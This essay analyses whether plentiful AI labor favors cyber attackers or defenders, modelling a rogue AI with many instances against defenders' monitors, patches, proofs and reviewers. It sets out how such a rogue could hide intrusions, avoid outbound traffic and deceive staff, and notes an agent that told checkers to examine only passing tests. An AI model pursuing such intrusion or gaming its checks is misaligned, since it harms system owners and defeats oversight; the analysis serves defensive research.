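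Chainguard, a company that sells secured versions of open-source software, describes the same obstacle in The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026). It had collected more than 40,000 findings since June and produced more than 2,000 patches. It says the bottleneck was disclosing fixes responsibly, not writing them. The patches cover only about 5% of the findings, which is weak support for the claim that writing them wasn't the bottleneck. But the company also found that many flaws affect only old versions of a program, and maintainers usually won't accept patches for versions they have replaced.

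### Maintainers and the flood of reports

Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reported in March that AI agents were swamping open-source maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. The curl project began paying outsiders for reports of flaws in April 2019 and stopped at the end of January 2026. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described the decision in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". The project's notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, blamed the reward for tempting people to "make up" problems.

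The reports then improved, but there were still too many for maintainers to handle. Maintainers have to check every report and also fix the bugs described in the true ones. More accurate AI shifts their work from rejecting reports to repairing software, and may increase their total workload. By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year.

*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes Jeremy Stanley, an open-source developer, who described an "unending deluge" and noted that maintainers were also using AI tools to write the fixes. In such a project, AI does much of the work before and after the human check, but a person still has to do the check. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly so that they had time to design patches.

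Projects with more people may be able to keep up with the flaws AI finds. In November, Torvalds suspected that the surge of AI-prompted patches to Linux had peaked. If he was right, the overload there came from a backlog of old flaws that maintainers could work through. It could return if models' ability to find flaws jumps again.

### Bank of America hires people

*Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses* (Faridi, 2026) reports, from an interview with the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, that the bank added 1,000 contractors to a staff of 3,000 in the second quarter of 2026.

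The bank could afford as many AI instances as it wanted but still paid for contractors, which suggests it had too few people for the work that remains after a bug is found. The contractors increased its human workforce by a third, whereas several Glasswing partners told Anthropic that their rate of finding bugs had risen more than tenfold. If people limited the bank's output, a third more people allowed at most a third more fixes, however many bugs the models found.

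Bank of America's hiring is weaker evidence that the work needed people. The contractors worked through patches and other fixes, and AI might do some of that today if the bank let it into its systems. It is also unclear how much the fixes cost. Moynihan spoke of hundreds of millions of dollars in a quarter, but Kobie (2026), in *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*, notes that this included work on money-laundering controls after a near-record fine.

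### AI reviewers

Defenders with spare compute could use AI to check the AI's work. In the monitoring example, suppose a second model rereads every alarm and keeps 99% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones. About 98 real alarms and 1,000 false ones would remain, and reviewers could check them all in a morning.

This works only if the second model's errors are independent of the first's. Suppose both are copies of the same model, and 20% of the false alarms mislead the second copy for the same reason they misled the first. About 20,800 false alarms would then survive, enough to fill the human reviewers' day. Adding a third and a fourth copy would not remove the 20,000 that mislead every copy. Defenders would do better with a different model, or with different evidence, such as the employee's travel records instead of the login that looked odd.

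AI reviewers already do useful sorting, as at Hugging Face, but replacing the human check is harder, and simple accuracy is a misleading measure of whether they can do it. Since 94% of Glasswing's reviewed findings were valid, an AI that approved everything would agree with the human reviewers 94% of the time. The better measure is how often an AI reviewer would reject the 367 findings that the firms rejected, and how often it would reject valid ones. AISLE's test of six models on code that developers had already fixed gives reason for caution, because three of the models reported a flaw in every run.

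### Findings that come with a demonstration

A finder can prove that a program fails by supplying an input that makes it fail. Reviewers then run the input instead of working through an argument. Defenders can automate this step, so each reviewer can check many more reported failures.

Stenberg's account of 45 claimed vulnerabilities that OSS Scanner sent to curl in November, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, is a good test, since each report came with a demonstration. The curl team's verdicts were:

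| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| The reverse of the truth | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 described a real problem. When Mythos first scanned curl in the spring, only two of its five findings were real, according to Garrity. The later scan may have used a better model, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to demonstrations.

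The scanner called all 45 problems vulnerabilities, and the team agreed on 11% of them. A crash on a strange input proves that the code has a bug, but whether an attacker could supply that input depends on how people use the program. The team had also become stricter about what it called a vulnerability. Its members still had to read reports that Stenberg found far too long, and they usually had to write the fixes themselves. When the post appeared, 11 of the bugs were still unresolved.

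An exploit is easier to check than a patch. A rogue AI can run the exploit, and if it works, nothing more needs checking. Defenders can test that a patch stops the exploit, but they also have to know that the patch breaks nothing else.

### Machine-checked proofs

A mathematical proof could cover every input instead of one. A programmer writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do, and then a proof that the code meets it. A small program called a proof checker checks each step and rejects any that are wrong, so the proof's author doesn't have to be trustworthy.

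Proofs have worked well on small, important programs. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) proved that about 8,700 lines of C at the core of an operating system met their specification. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang et al., 2011) reports that about six years of processor time failed to make CompCert, a compiler verified by proof, produce wrong code, though testing found such errors in every other compiler in the study.

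Proving code correct used to take a prohibitive amount of labor. The seL4 proof took some 20 person-years, counting the tools the team had to build. AI models can now write much of a proof, and extra instances can share the work, so a defender with 100,000 instances could prove far more code correct than anyone has so far.

People would still have to check that the specification describes what they want, since a proof can't show that the specification itself is right. The specification of seL4 was 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the code. Most software has no specification, and writing one for a web browser or a hospital's billing system is hard. The proofs also rest on assumptions about hardware and any code they leave out. For now, machine-checked proofs can replace human review in components with a clear job, such as encryption or the code that separates one program's memory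 from another's.

### Approving less in an emergency

Defenders can also decide that waiting is more dangerous than making a mistake, as banks did after Mythos arrived. ARY News' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* cites one person who said banks were patching some flaws in days that might once have waited weeks, and another who said banks might have to take systems offline more often. Patching this quickly may also cause outages, and some bank executives blamed rushed fixes for those in November.

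Shorter disclosure deadlines make maintainers reorder their work but don't give them more hours, so the deadlines don't help if every flaw is urgent. Anthropic's disclosure policy allows maintainers only seven days when attackers are already using a flaw, and from January 2027 the company plans to allow 30 days for all serious flaws.

Defenders would probably do better to approve kinds of action in advance, beginning with those they can undo. For example, an AI could disconnect a suspicious machine for an hour while a person decides whether to keep it offline, so a mistake would interrupt work on that machine for only an hour. But in the monitoring example, defenders who acted on every alarm would interrupt about 100,000 harmless logins a day. An independent second check before each action would reduce that to about 1,000, which a large organization might tolerate during an attack.

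## Whether abundant AI labor can cover every weak point

A patch that passes review closes one opening, but an intruder may need only one that everybody missed. People in computer security call this the defender's dilemma. Bejtlich (2009) writes in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* that an intruder who takes over one of a company's machines can usually go on to take the rest. A company's attack surface is every point where someone could attack it, including its servers, laptops, cloud accounts, suppliers' software and staff. No security team has ever had time to look closely at all of these, but 100,000 AI workers might.

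### The chance of at least one opening

Suppose an organization has n points, and each has a probability p of containing a flaw that an intruder could use. If the points are independent, the chance that at least one is open is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an organization has 1,000 points and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being open to attack, there is about a 63% chance that at least one is open.

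| Chance of a usable flaw at each point | 1,000 points | 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 1% | 10% |

Making every point ten times safer cuts the risk from 63% to 10%, but multiplying the number of points by ten cancels the gain. Lohn expects that AI could enlarge attack surfaces by speeding up software development.

Real points are not independent, because many of them run the same code. If all 1,000 points ran one program, there would be a 0.1% chance that every point was open and a 99.9% chance that none was. The average number of openings would still be one, as with independent points, but the organization would be far less likely to have any. But a flaw in a popular library, such as Heartbleed in OpenSSL, opens thousands of organizations around the world on the same day, which would suit a rogue AI that doesn't care whose machines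 it gets. Lohn suggests that AI developers could vary their designs so that one flaw doesn't open everything. This would lose some of the benefit of many companies paying to search the same code.

Weaknesses also cluster inside an organization, so where extra AI labor goes can matter more than how much of it there is. Suppose staff maintain 900 of the 1,000 points, which have a 0.01% chance of a usable flaw each, and nobody maintains the other 100, which have a 1% chance each. The chance of at least one usable flaw is 67%. If AI workers make the 900 maintained points ten times safer, that chance falls only to 64%, but if they do the same for the 100 neglected points, it falls to 17%.

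Lohn imagines a strong defending AI that closes off a million methods of attack and a weaker attacking AI that knows only a thousand. If the attacker's thousand are drawn at random from all the methods that could work, and the defender has closed off 99.9% of those, the chance that at least one still works is again 63%. If the stronger AI always finds whatever the weaker one finds, none of them works. Separate searchers have found the same flaws at low rates, which suggests that the truth lies between these two cases.

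### What cheap inspection changes

Defenders had mostly given up on closing every weak point, which was sensible when each inspection took an expert's time. Mozilla describes the old aim as making exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them.

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which staff at Britain's AISI used several frontier models to search a copy of the institute's own research platform for misconfigurations, which are settings that give someone more access than the owner intended. The platform runs on Amazon's cloud, and the copy held no real data. The exercise assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other researchers' data.

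AISI tried three methods. A coding agent read the source code, an autonomous agent probed the running system, and a security researcher directed a model, approving each action. Reading the code was the easiest to start and produced the most reports of serious problems. It also took the most human time, because only experienced engineers could tell that many of the problems were minor, deliberate or already handled elsewhere.

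The other two methods found a path that AISI's engineers thought routine review would probably have missed. The path combined five steps and let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

At that price, a shortage of expert attention is a weak reason to leave a system unexamined. But AISI could also act on what it found because it owned the platform, its staff had the authority to change the settings, and its engineers understood the code well enough to judge the reports. Hospitals and other outside owners may not give AI workers the same access and authority, and some old devices have no fix.

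Withers raises a different worry, that defenders have to pay to check every system while attackers pay only for the few they choose. At £150 a search, checking 1,000 systems would cost £150,000, and an attacker could try ten of them for £1,500. Falling prices should soon make a search like AISI's cheap enough for almost anyone, but the newest models stay expensive. An attacker who uses one on a handful of targets could find flaws that defenders missed when they ran an older model on every system.

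### The intruder's dilemma

In most attacks, getting in is only the first step. The intruder must then stay unnoticed, because one sign of the break-in is enough to start an investigation. Bejtlich calls this the intruder's dilemma. Each additional machine the intruder enters leaves more signs, so a larger break-in is easier to notice.

Suppose an intrusion takes 30 steps, such as logging in to another machine or copying a file of passwords. If the defenders have the same independent chance of noticing each step, their chance of noticing the intrusion is:

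| Chance of noticing each step | 5 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 45% |
| 5% | 23% | 79% |
| 10% | 41% | 96% |

If AI workers read logs that nobody had time to read and raised the chance of detection per step from 2% to 10%, the defenders would go from missing most 30-step intrusions to catching nearly all of them, after about ten steps on average.

Short attacks are much harder to catch. A five-step path, like the one in AISI's platform, would go unnoticed 59% of the time even if defenders had a 10% chance of detecting each step. Lohn notes that Heartbleed could expose private data in a single step, because websites kept many users' data on servers that anyone could contact.

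The calculation also fails when a single cause hides every step. During AISI's exercise, a basic commercial alerting system flagged nothing that the autonomous agents did. A more advanced system detected repeated attempts to take on other accounts' credentials and some unexpected traffic. On a network with only the basic system, the chance of detection could have been close to zero at each of the 30 steps.

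Suppose there is a 30% chance that an intruder holds a password that makes everything it does look like an employee's normal work. The defenders' chance of noticing a 30-step intrusion then falls from 96% to 67%, and no number of extra steps could raise it above 70%. A different kind of record, such as network traffic stored on a machine the intruder can't reach, would help more than extra AI workers. According to Bejtlich, security teams often can't get such records because other departments own the computers and decide what they log.

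Withers expects AI to remove one of defenders' best chances to notice an intruder. Human attackers usually have to send instructions to the machines they have entered, and defenders can spot the traffic. Such traffic was central to uncovering how far Russian hackers had spread through software from SolarWinds, a supplier to many governments and companies. An AI that made its own decisions inside the network might not need to contact anyone.

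But Lohn observes that an attacker must either run its AI on the victim's computers or send data to a model elsewhere, and both can raise an alarm. A hospital's server room is unlikely to have enough AI chips for a large model, so a rogue AI there would have to keep sending traffic out or use a much weaker model. In a data center full of AI chips, it could run a large model locally.

An intruder who gets caught can also try again. If each attempt has a 4% chance of going unnoticed, 100 attempts give a 98% chance that at least one does, which restores the defender's dilemma. But failed attempts are risky, because defenders can trace a discovered attack to its source and disrupt the machines behind it. A criminal gang that loses its servers can rent more, but a rogue AI with 1,000 instances in a few places could lose a large part of its workforce each time a trace succeeded. The rogue would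 also have to stay hidden after getting in, and to keep a lasting foothold it would have to break in again after every eviction.

### Removing whole kinds of flaws

Defenders can reduce their number of weak points. An organization that switched off 500 of its 1,000 points would cut its chance of having at least one opening from 63% to 39% without finding any flaws. Retiring an old system usually means building a replacement for whatever it still does, which used to take scarce programmers.

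Changing the programming language can remove a whole kind of flaw. In C, a program can read or write memory that belongs to something else, or that it has already given up. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of all security vulnerabilities to such memory errors. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects most code that could cause these errors. If 70% of the flaws vanished from every point, the chance per point would fall from 0.1% to 0.03%, and the chance of an opening from 63% to 26%. Nobody would have to find the flaws first, so it wouldn't matter how hard the last few were to find.

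Few organizations could afford to rewrite large programs by hand. Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript, had 535,496 lines of code in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. Its creator, Sumner, explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the team could have kept fixing memory bugs one at a time forever. Instead, about 64 copies of Claude translated the program into Rust in 11 days, for about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

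Two AI reviewers checked each piece of the translation, and the new version had to pass Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. The translation still introduced 19 known errors, which the team has fixed. One exposed an old bug that would have written data just past the end of a list, but the Rust version crashed instead. About 4% of the new code is still in sections where Rust relaxes its memory rules. Anthropic owns Bun, so the company is reporting on its own model. Anthropic also says that individual developers there moved ten code packages to new languages within a month.

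In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to translate six programs of 6,000 to 23,000 lines for $460 to $1,780 each, with one to eleven short interventions by a person. To test the security benefit directly, they put 20 old vulnerabilities back into a JavaScript interpreter and then translated that too. The Rust version eliminated 14 of them and turned 4 into less dangerous failures. The other 2 were crashes from running out of a certain kind of memory, which Rust doesn't prevent.

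The translations passed every test the agents had seen but only 62% to 92% of the tests the researchers withheld. A hospital couldn't switch to a program that mishandled one case in five, however secure it was. The agents ran on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Wang and colleagues had them translate the largest program in one go, the coordinating agent eventually told the checkers to look only at tests that already passed.

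Machine-checked proofs can rule out more than memory errors. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calculates that the proof of seL4 took half a person-day per line of code, and guesses that only a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs. Two MIT researchers, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), have since used Claude agents to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching. They report in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* that 6,657 lines took 102 days. Even if both worked every day, that is about 0.03 person-days per line, a sixteenth of the figure for seL4. The comparison is rough, because the two proofs establish different things.

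The agents wrote about 1.3 million lines of proof, and the work exposed 11 bugs in xv6. After each change to the system, an agent repaired all the affected proofs within several hours. Such repair matters for software that needs frequent patches, since every patch would otherwise undo some of the verification.

People were still heavily involved. Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, and agents sometimes worked for days without progress until the two had stated the goal more precisely. Near the end, they learned that their guarantee that files survive a crash was empty, because it assumed that the system started with a fresh disk every time. The proof checker had accepted it because the proof was correct for the statement as written.

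*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives a similar example. AI agents wrote a program for encrypted connections that passed every proof but failed on its first encrypted message to a standard program. It had combined two pieces of data in the wrong order, and nobody had specified the right one. From one comparison with a junior developer's work, Philipp estimates that with AI, verification needed 20 to 40 times less human supervision. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that agents proved a library correct in 11.4 hours, after people had written the statements to prove.

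Verified code seems to hold up well under attack. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a weekend in which an AI agent ran 105 million tests on a file-compression program that ten other agents had written and proved correct in the language Lean. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a way to crash an unverified part of the program, and a memory error in the underlying system that runs Lean programs, which affects all of them. An intruder would look for openings in places like these.

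### Well-run organizations, neglected systems and people

A company with its own programmers and control of its machines can do most of these things together. Memory-safe code cuts the chance of an opening from 63% to 26%, and making what remains ten times safer cuts it to 3%. An intruder who found the opening would then have a 4% chance of getting through 30 steps unnoticed, so an intruder could exploit an opening undetected about one time in 800. The inputs are invented and the calculation assumes independence, but it suggests that a company can greatly reduce its risk without closing every opening. Lohn thinks AI defenders could disprove the common belief that the best attackers can breach any target with enough time, if they found and fixed most of what was left to exploit. The company would still be exposed to flaws in its suppliers' code and to a rogue with a better model.

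Lohn argues that if expert-level AI were widely available, small organizations could become harder targets than large ones because they have fewer points to defend. But someone would have to let the AI in, and *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists adoption as a barrier that could remain after AI makes the tools better and cheaper. For neglected systems, extra labor helps most where a supplier can update every customer automatically. Where no supplier can, the dilemma is about as bad as before, and it gets worse if attackers' labor is also cheap.

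Inspection helps least when the weak point is a person. According to Withers, experts generally agreed by 2025 that advanced AI had helped attackers most with social engineering, or tricking people into giving access. AI removes the spelling mistakes that used to give away many fraudulent emails. A rogue instance could also carry on a separate conversation with each of 1,000 employees for weeks. If each employee had a 1% chance of being fooled, the instance would almost certainly fool at least one. If training cut that chance to 0.1%, the instance would still have a 63% chance of fooling at least one.

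Defenders can't patch people the way they patch software, so they have to make sure that one person's mistake isn't enough for an attack to succeed. They could require two people to approve a large payment, and have staff log in with a physical key that a thief can't copy remotely. Lohn suggests delaying dangerous actions, such as large file transfers, until a person approves them. Measures like these add steps to the attack, which gives AI workers watching the network more chances to notice it.

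Replacing the staff with AI workers would create a different problem, because AI systems tend to be vulnerable to the same kinds of manipulation as each other. A message that fools one copy of a model could fool all 100,000 copies, whereas employees differ in what fools them. Lohn counts the people in an organization as a form of resilience, since hackers can't control them directly. Defenders who want to keep that protection would need people, or at least several different models, wherever a single approval could do great damage.

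## Whether attack or defense gains more from added AI labor

Cheaper AI labor lets defenders check more of their weak points and attackers try more of them. N, the multiple of defensive work that defenders need to win, could therefore rise or fall as both sides use more AI labor.

### Growth on both sides at once

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that when both sides invest more, the attacker often benefits at first and the defender later. In their example, a wall along half of a country's border does little, because the attacker goes around it, so finishing the wall much more than doubles its value. France built the Maginot Line of forts before the Second World War but did not extend it along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany attacked through Belgium. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have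 done better.

Their model of an invasion shows how this works. Suppose a front has ten points, and at most one unit of troops can usefully fight for each side at any point. Attackers lose two units for every defending unit they overcome. The defenders don't know where the attack will come, so they spread out evenly, while the attackers pack their troops into as few points as possible. If the two armies are the same size, the results are:

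| Size of each army | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Troops that break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |

When both armies are small, the front is thinly held, so a somewhat larger attacking army gets more troops through. But attackers can fit only one unit into each point of the front, while defenders can keep adding troops to every point until the attackers can't get past.

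The Allied landings in Normandy followed a similar pattern. The Allies misled Germany about where they would land, which forced it to spread out its troops. Congestion on one beach suggests the Allies were near the limit of how many troops they could use there. Germany could have defended every plausible beach more easily if both armies had been much larger, while the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve their aims if both had been much smaller.

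Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to software flaws. Suppose a program has F flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random, and the defenders find and fix D of them at random. Then, on average:

flaws that only the attacker knows = A × (1 − D/F)

If a program has ten flaws and each side finds five at random, the attacker knows of 2.5 flaws, on average, that the defender missed. If each side finds all ten, the attacker has no such flaws.

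The lead that defenders need also changes with scale. In a program with 1,000 flaws, holding a rogue AI to an average of one secret flaw would take:

| Flaws the rogue finds | Flaws the defenders must find | Lead they need |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 250 to 1 |
| 10 | 900 | 90 to 1 |
| 100 | 990 | 9.9 to 1 |

In this model, N falls as searching takes less compute for both sides. A lead of 100 to 1 is enough once the rogue AI can find about nine flaws.

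Defenders gain the advantage only if they can find nearly every flaw, and find them faster than programmers add new ones. The formula understates how hard this is, because it assumes that the last flaw takes no more searching to find than the first. In the fuzzing experiments, each doubling of the search found about as many new flaws as the previous doubling. If both sides use the same tool and the defenders keep a 100-to-1 lead, the rogue's expected number of secret flaws therefore stays the same however much both sides increase their search, until the flaws start to run out. Garfinkel and Dafoe still expect defense to gain eventually, because a program has a finite number of flaws.

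The model also assumes that a flaw is useless to the attacker as soon as the defenders find it, which ignores the patch gap. But it assumes that the two sides find the same flaw only by chance. If both sides use similar AI tools, bug collisions would probably be more common than that, which favors the defenders.

In some contests, defense may never gain the advantage. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a warship that fires one interceptor at each incoming missile. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting, one missile in ten gets through. If the missiles and interceptors both increase tenfold, ten times as many missiles get through. The ship can't fire an unlimited number of interceptors, because they would get in one another's way.

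Finding flaws in code resembles holding a front, since defenders could in principle cover all of it. Watching for intruders can be more like missile defense. If monitors catch 90% of break-in attempts, and that rate stays the same as attempts and monitors both increase tenfold, ten times as many intruders go uncaught. To reduce that number, defenders have to catch a larger share of attempts.

### What a bigger budget buys an attacker

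The most direct measurements come from the simulated company network that Breunig used to argue that security is a spending contest. A full attack on it takes 32 steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports how far seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 got through the attack. Performance rose with the logarithm of the token budget, with no sign of levelling off. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

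Newer models made a larger difference than extra tokens did. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest model in the study, completed 1.7 steps on average, while Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. That is almost a sixfold increase in eighteen months, whereas using ten times as many tokens increased the number of steps by a factor of at most 1.6. This supports antirez's view that using a better model helps more than using more tokens, at least for one attempt at a long attack.

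The best run in that study completed 22 steps. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models have since finished the whole attack, but none with less than 30 million tokens. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, increasing the number of tokens twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, made the tasks that the leading models could reliably do about seven times as long, from about 2 hours of a skilled person's work to about 14.

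Larger budgets don't always help attackers:

- Older models gained less from extra tokens than newer ones, as AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found in tests with Irregular, an AI security company. On hard tasks, the cost of each success fell as the budget grew and then rose again. AISI expects this because, beyond some point, extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong.
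- On a simulated industrial control system, where an attack takes seven steps, the newest models in the seven-model study averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps and never completed more than three.
- GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, gained only 2.6 percentage points on a set of hacking challenges when its budget rose from $0.80 to $2.10, because it had already solved most of them.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to tests like these, since models may soon complete most tests without them. On a real network, a longer attack would leave more traces for defenders to notice, so extra tokens would probably help an attacker less than they did in AISI's tests.

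### Attack and investigation on the same budget

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, July 2026) compares what extra money buys in attack and in defense. The study ran AI models on a test of each, using the same agent software and changing only the tools. The attack test, Cybench, has 39 challenges from hacking competitions in which the agent must break into something to obtain a hidden string of text. The defense test, BOTS v1, has 31 questions about two attacks on a fictional company. The agent answers them by searching the company's logs and, if it chooses, looking up outside information about addresses and files.

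Most agents could spend up to $2.10 on each task. The researchers recalculated the scores as if the limit had been $0.80, counting any task that cost more as a failure. Scores on the defense test are shares of the points available.

| Model | Attack, $0.80 | Attack, $2.10 | Investigation, $0.80 | Investigation, $2.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
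| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |

Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Flash gained much more on attack than on investigation, while GPT-5.5 gained more on investigation. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained four points on investigation, but its attack run had a $0.75 limit, so it couldn't show a gain on attack.

Kassianik and colleagues also gave DeepSeek V4 Flash $4.20 per investigation question. It made about 500 more searches and other tool calls, but its score rose by less than one point, which could easily be chance. Opus 4.8 got the highest score with 603 calls, compared with more than 4,000 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The researchers conclude that a good investigation depends on choosing the right searches. Extra money often paid for more searching after an agent had missed the important clue.

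Part of the difference comes from how much room each model had to improve. Opus 4.8 had already scored 91.3% on investigation with the small budget, so it could gain at most 8.7 points. The larger budget closed about 30% of that gap, compared with 42% of its gap on attack. GPT-5.5 closed 27% of its gap on investigation and about 30% on attack. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash differed greatly between the two tasks, closing 43% of its gap on attack and none on investigation. Some of its investigations hit a limit of 250 messages, so it might have done better with a higher limit.

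The questions are also old and public, so models may have seen the answers in training. Given only the questions, with no logs or tools, Opus 4.8 scored 50% and GPT-5.5 scored 55%. Spending more can't improve an answer that a model already remembers. The agents also received the earlier answers that 23 of the 31 questions depended on. A real investigator has to work those out, and a larger budget might help most there.

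The study is therefore weak evidence that investigation gains less from compute than attack does. The authors present the result as a finding about test design and make no final claim about real security teams.

There is still good reason to expect attack and defense to gain differently from extra compute. AISI found that it helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. An attacker knows when a password has opened a machine, but an investigator who names the wrong machine as the intruder's starting point may get no sign of the mistake.

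But this difference doesn't neatly separate attack from defense. Searching code for flaws is defensive work that an agent can check by seeing whether the program crashes. Bigger budgets helped the agents that Shi and colleagues tested on this work. Attackers also do work that is hard to check, such as guessing which stolen files are valuable or whether anyone has noticed the intrusion. Extra compute should therefore help defenders more in code audits than in monitoring, unless they find ways to confirm what their monitors report.

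### Longer runs and more runs

Nearly all of these budgets lengthen a single attempt, so they are weak evidence about the effect of running more instances. With 100 times as many chips, the defenders can make 100 times as many attempts in a day, but limits on serial speed keep them from making each attempt 100 times as long. In the running example, each of the rogue's 1,000 instances could spend 100 million tokens on an attack if the rogue were willing to wait. The defenders' 100,000 instances would need just as long for attempts of the same length.

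AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. One long attempt uses as many tokens as 25 short ones. If each short attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of the 25 succeeds 72% of the time, compared with 30% for the long attempt. But the 5% could also be an average over tasks that the model always solves in a short attempt and tasks that it never does. In that case, 25 short attempts still solve only 5% of the tasks, while one long attempt solves 30%.

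The 32-step attack seems closer to the second case. Thirty attempts of 1 million tokens use as many tokens as one attempt of 30 million, but based on AISI's results, none of the shorter attempts would finish, however many instances ran. An attacker therefore needs enough tokens per attempt before adding instances helps.

Short attempts can add up if each one starts where another stopped. RAND saw one AI model build on a different model's progress against a target, which saved time and money. RAND warns that this could happen on real systems that their owners have only partly patched or cleaned up after a break-in. A rogue AI could pass work between its instances in the same way, though they would still have to take turns. Defenders can also do this by leaving good notes for the next investigator.

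A better experiment would keep the total compute fixed and vary how the agents spend it, from one very long attempt to thousands of short ones. Running it with both attackers and defenders, on a network where each side could respond to the other, would show how much a side gains from having a hundred times as many agents as its opponent.

### How the work on each side divides

Attack and defense both include some jobs that thousands of instances can share easily and others that they can't:

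| Task | How it divides | What limits extra workers |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | | |
| Scanning for exposed machines | By address | Ordinary programs already do this quickly |
| Phishing (fraudulent messages) | By recipient | The number of people worth fooling |
| Testing stolen passwords | By account | Limits on login attempts, and second login steps |
| Moving through a network | Hardly at all | Each step depends on the one before |
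| **Defense** | | |
| Auditing code | By file or function | Review, and flaws that the model can't find |
| Reading logs | By machine or hour | False alarms |
| Containing an intruder | By machine or account | Waiting for the trace to finish |
| Installing fixes | By machine | Testing, cautious rollout and owners' permission |

An attack is usually easiest to split among many AI instances at the start, when thousands of them can look for a way in at once. Defensive work is also easiest to split up before a break-in, so abundant labor on both sides should lead to many more attempted break-ins against systems that defenders have searched more thoroughly for weaknesses.

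GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November report by the US Congress's audit office, describes two cases of attackers using AI. In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to run a widespread attack, and used stolen passwords to get into several devices that had weak passwords and no second login step. In June, investigators found an attacker using multiple AI agents to test malicious code against different security products and to look for new techniques in published security research. This testing is easy to split among agents because each can take a different product.

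Defenders don't need to match the labor that attackers put into stealing passwords. A second login step makes most stolen passwords useless whether the attacker has ten AI instances or 10,000, but only if owners turn it on.

More break-ins now begin with an exploited vulnerability, which divisible defensive work could prevent. Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) summarizes Verizon's 2026 report on more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches. Attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of them and by using stolen credentials in 13%, so exploits had overtaken credentials as the most common way in. Code audits could find many of those vulnerabilities, but owners would still have to install the fixes.

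### Incidents outside the laboratory

If AI helps attackers more than defenders, successful attacks should become more common as models improve. Models have become better at attacking. In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test how well AI can build exploits. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025.

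In *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, Edelman compared polls that Epoch AI and Ipsos ran in June and September 2026. The share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident showed no detectable increase since Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. But three months is a short time, a poll can miss a small rise, and people don't always know that someone has stolen their data from a company.

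By contrast, Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026), published in November, cites data from the insurance broker Marsh showing a sharp rise in incidents reported by businesses. Both findings could be true if attackers with AI concentrate on companies, which usually have more to steal. Companies may also be detecting or reporting more of the attacks they face.

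Public reports of attacks that used AI have increased too. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website that collects them, lists 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to November 17. AI did some of the attack work itself in none of the 2024 cases, 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases.

These figures cover what people noticed and wrote about, which the site warns isn't the same as what happened. Only 57 of its 289 cases since 2023 come from two or more independent publishers. Counts from AI companies have a similar problem. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, but that number depends partly on how hard the company looked.

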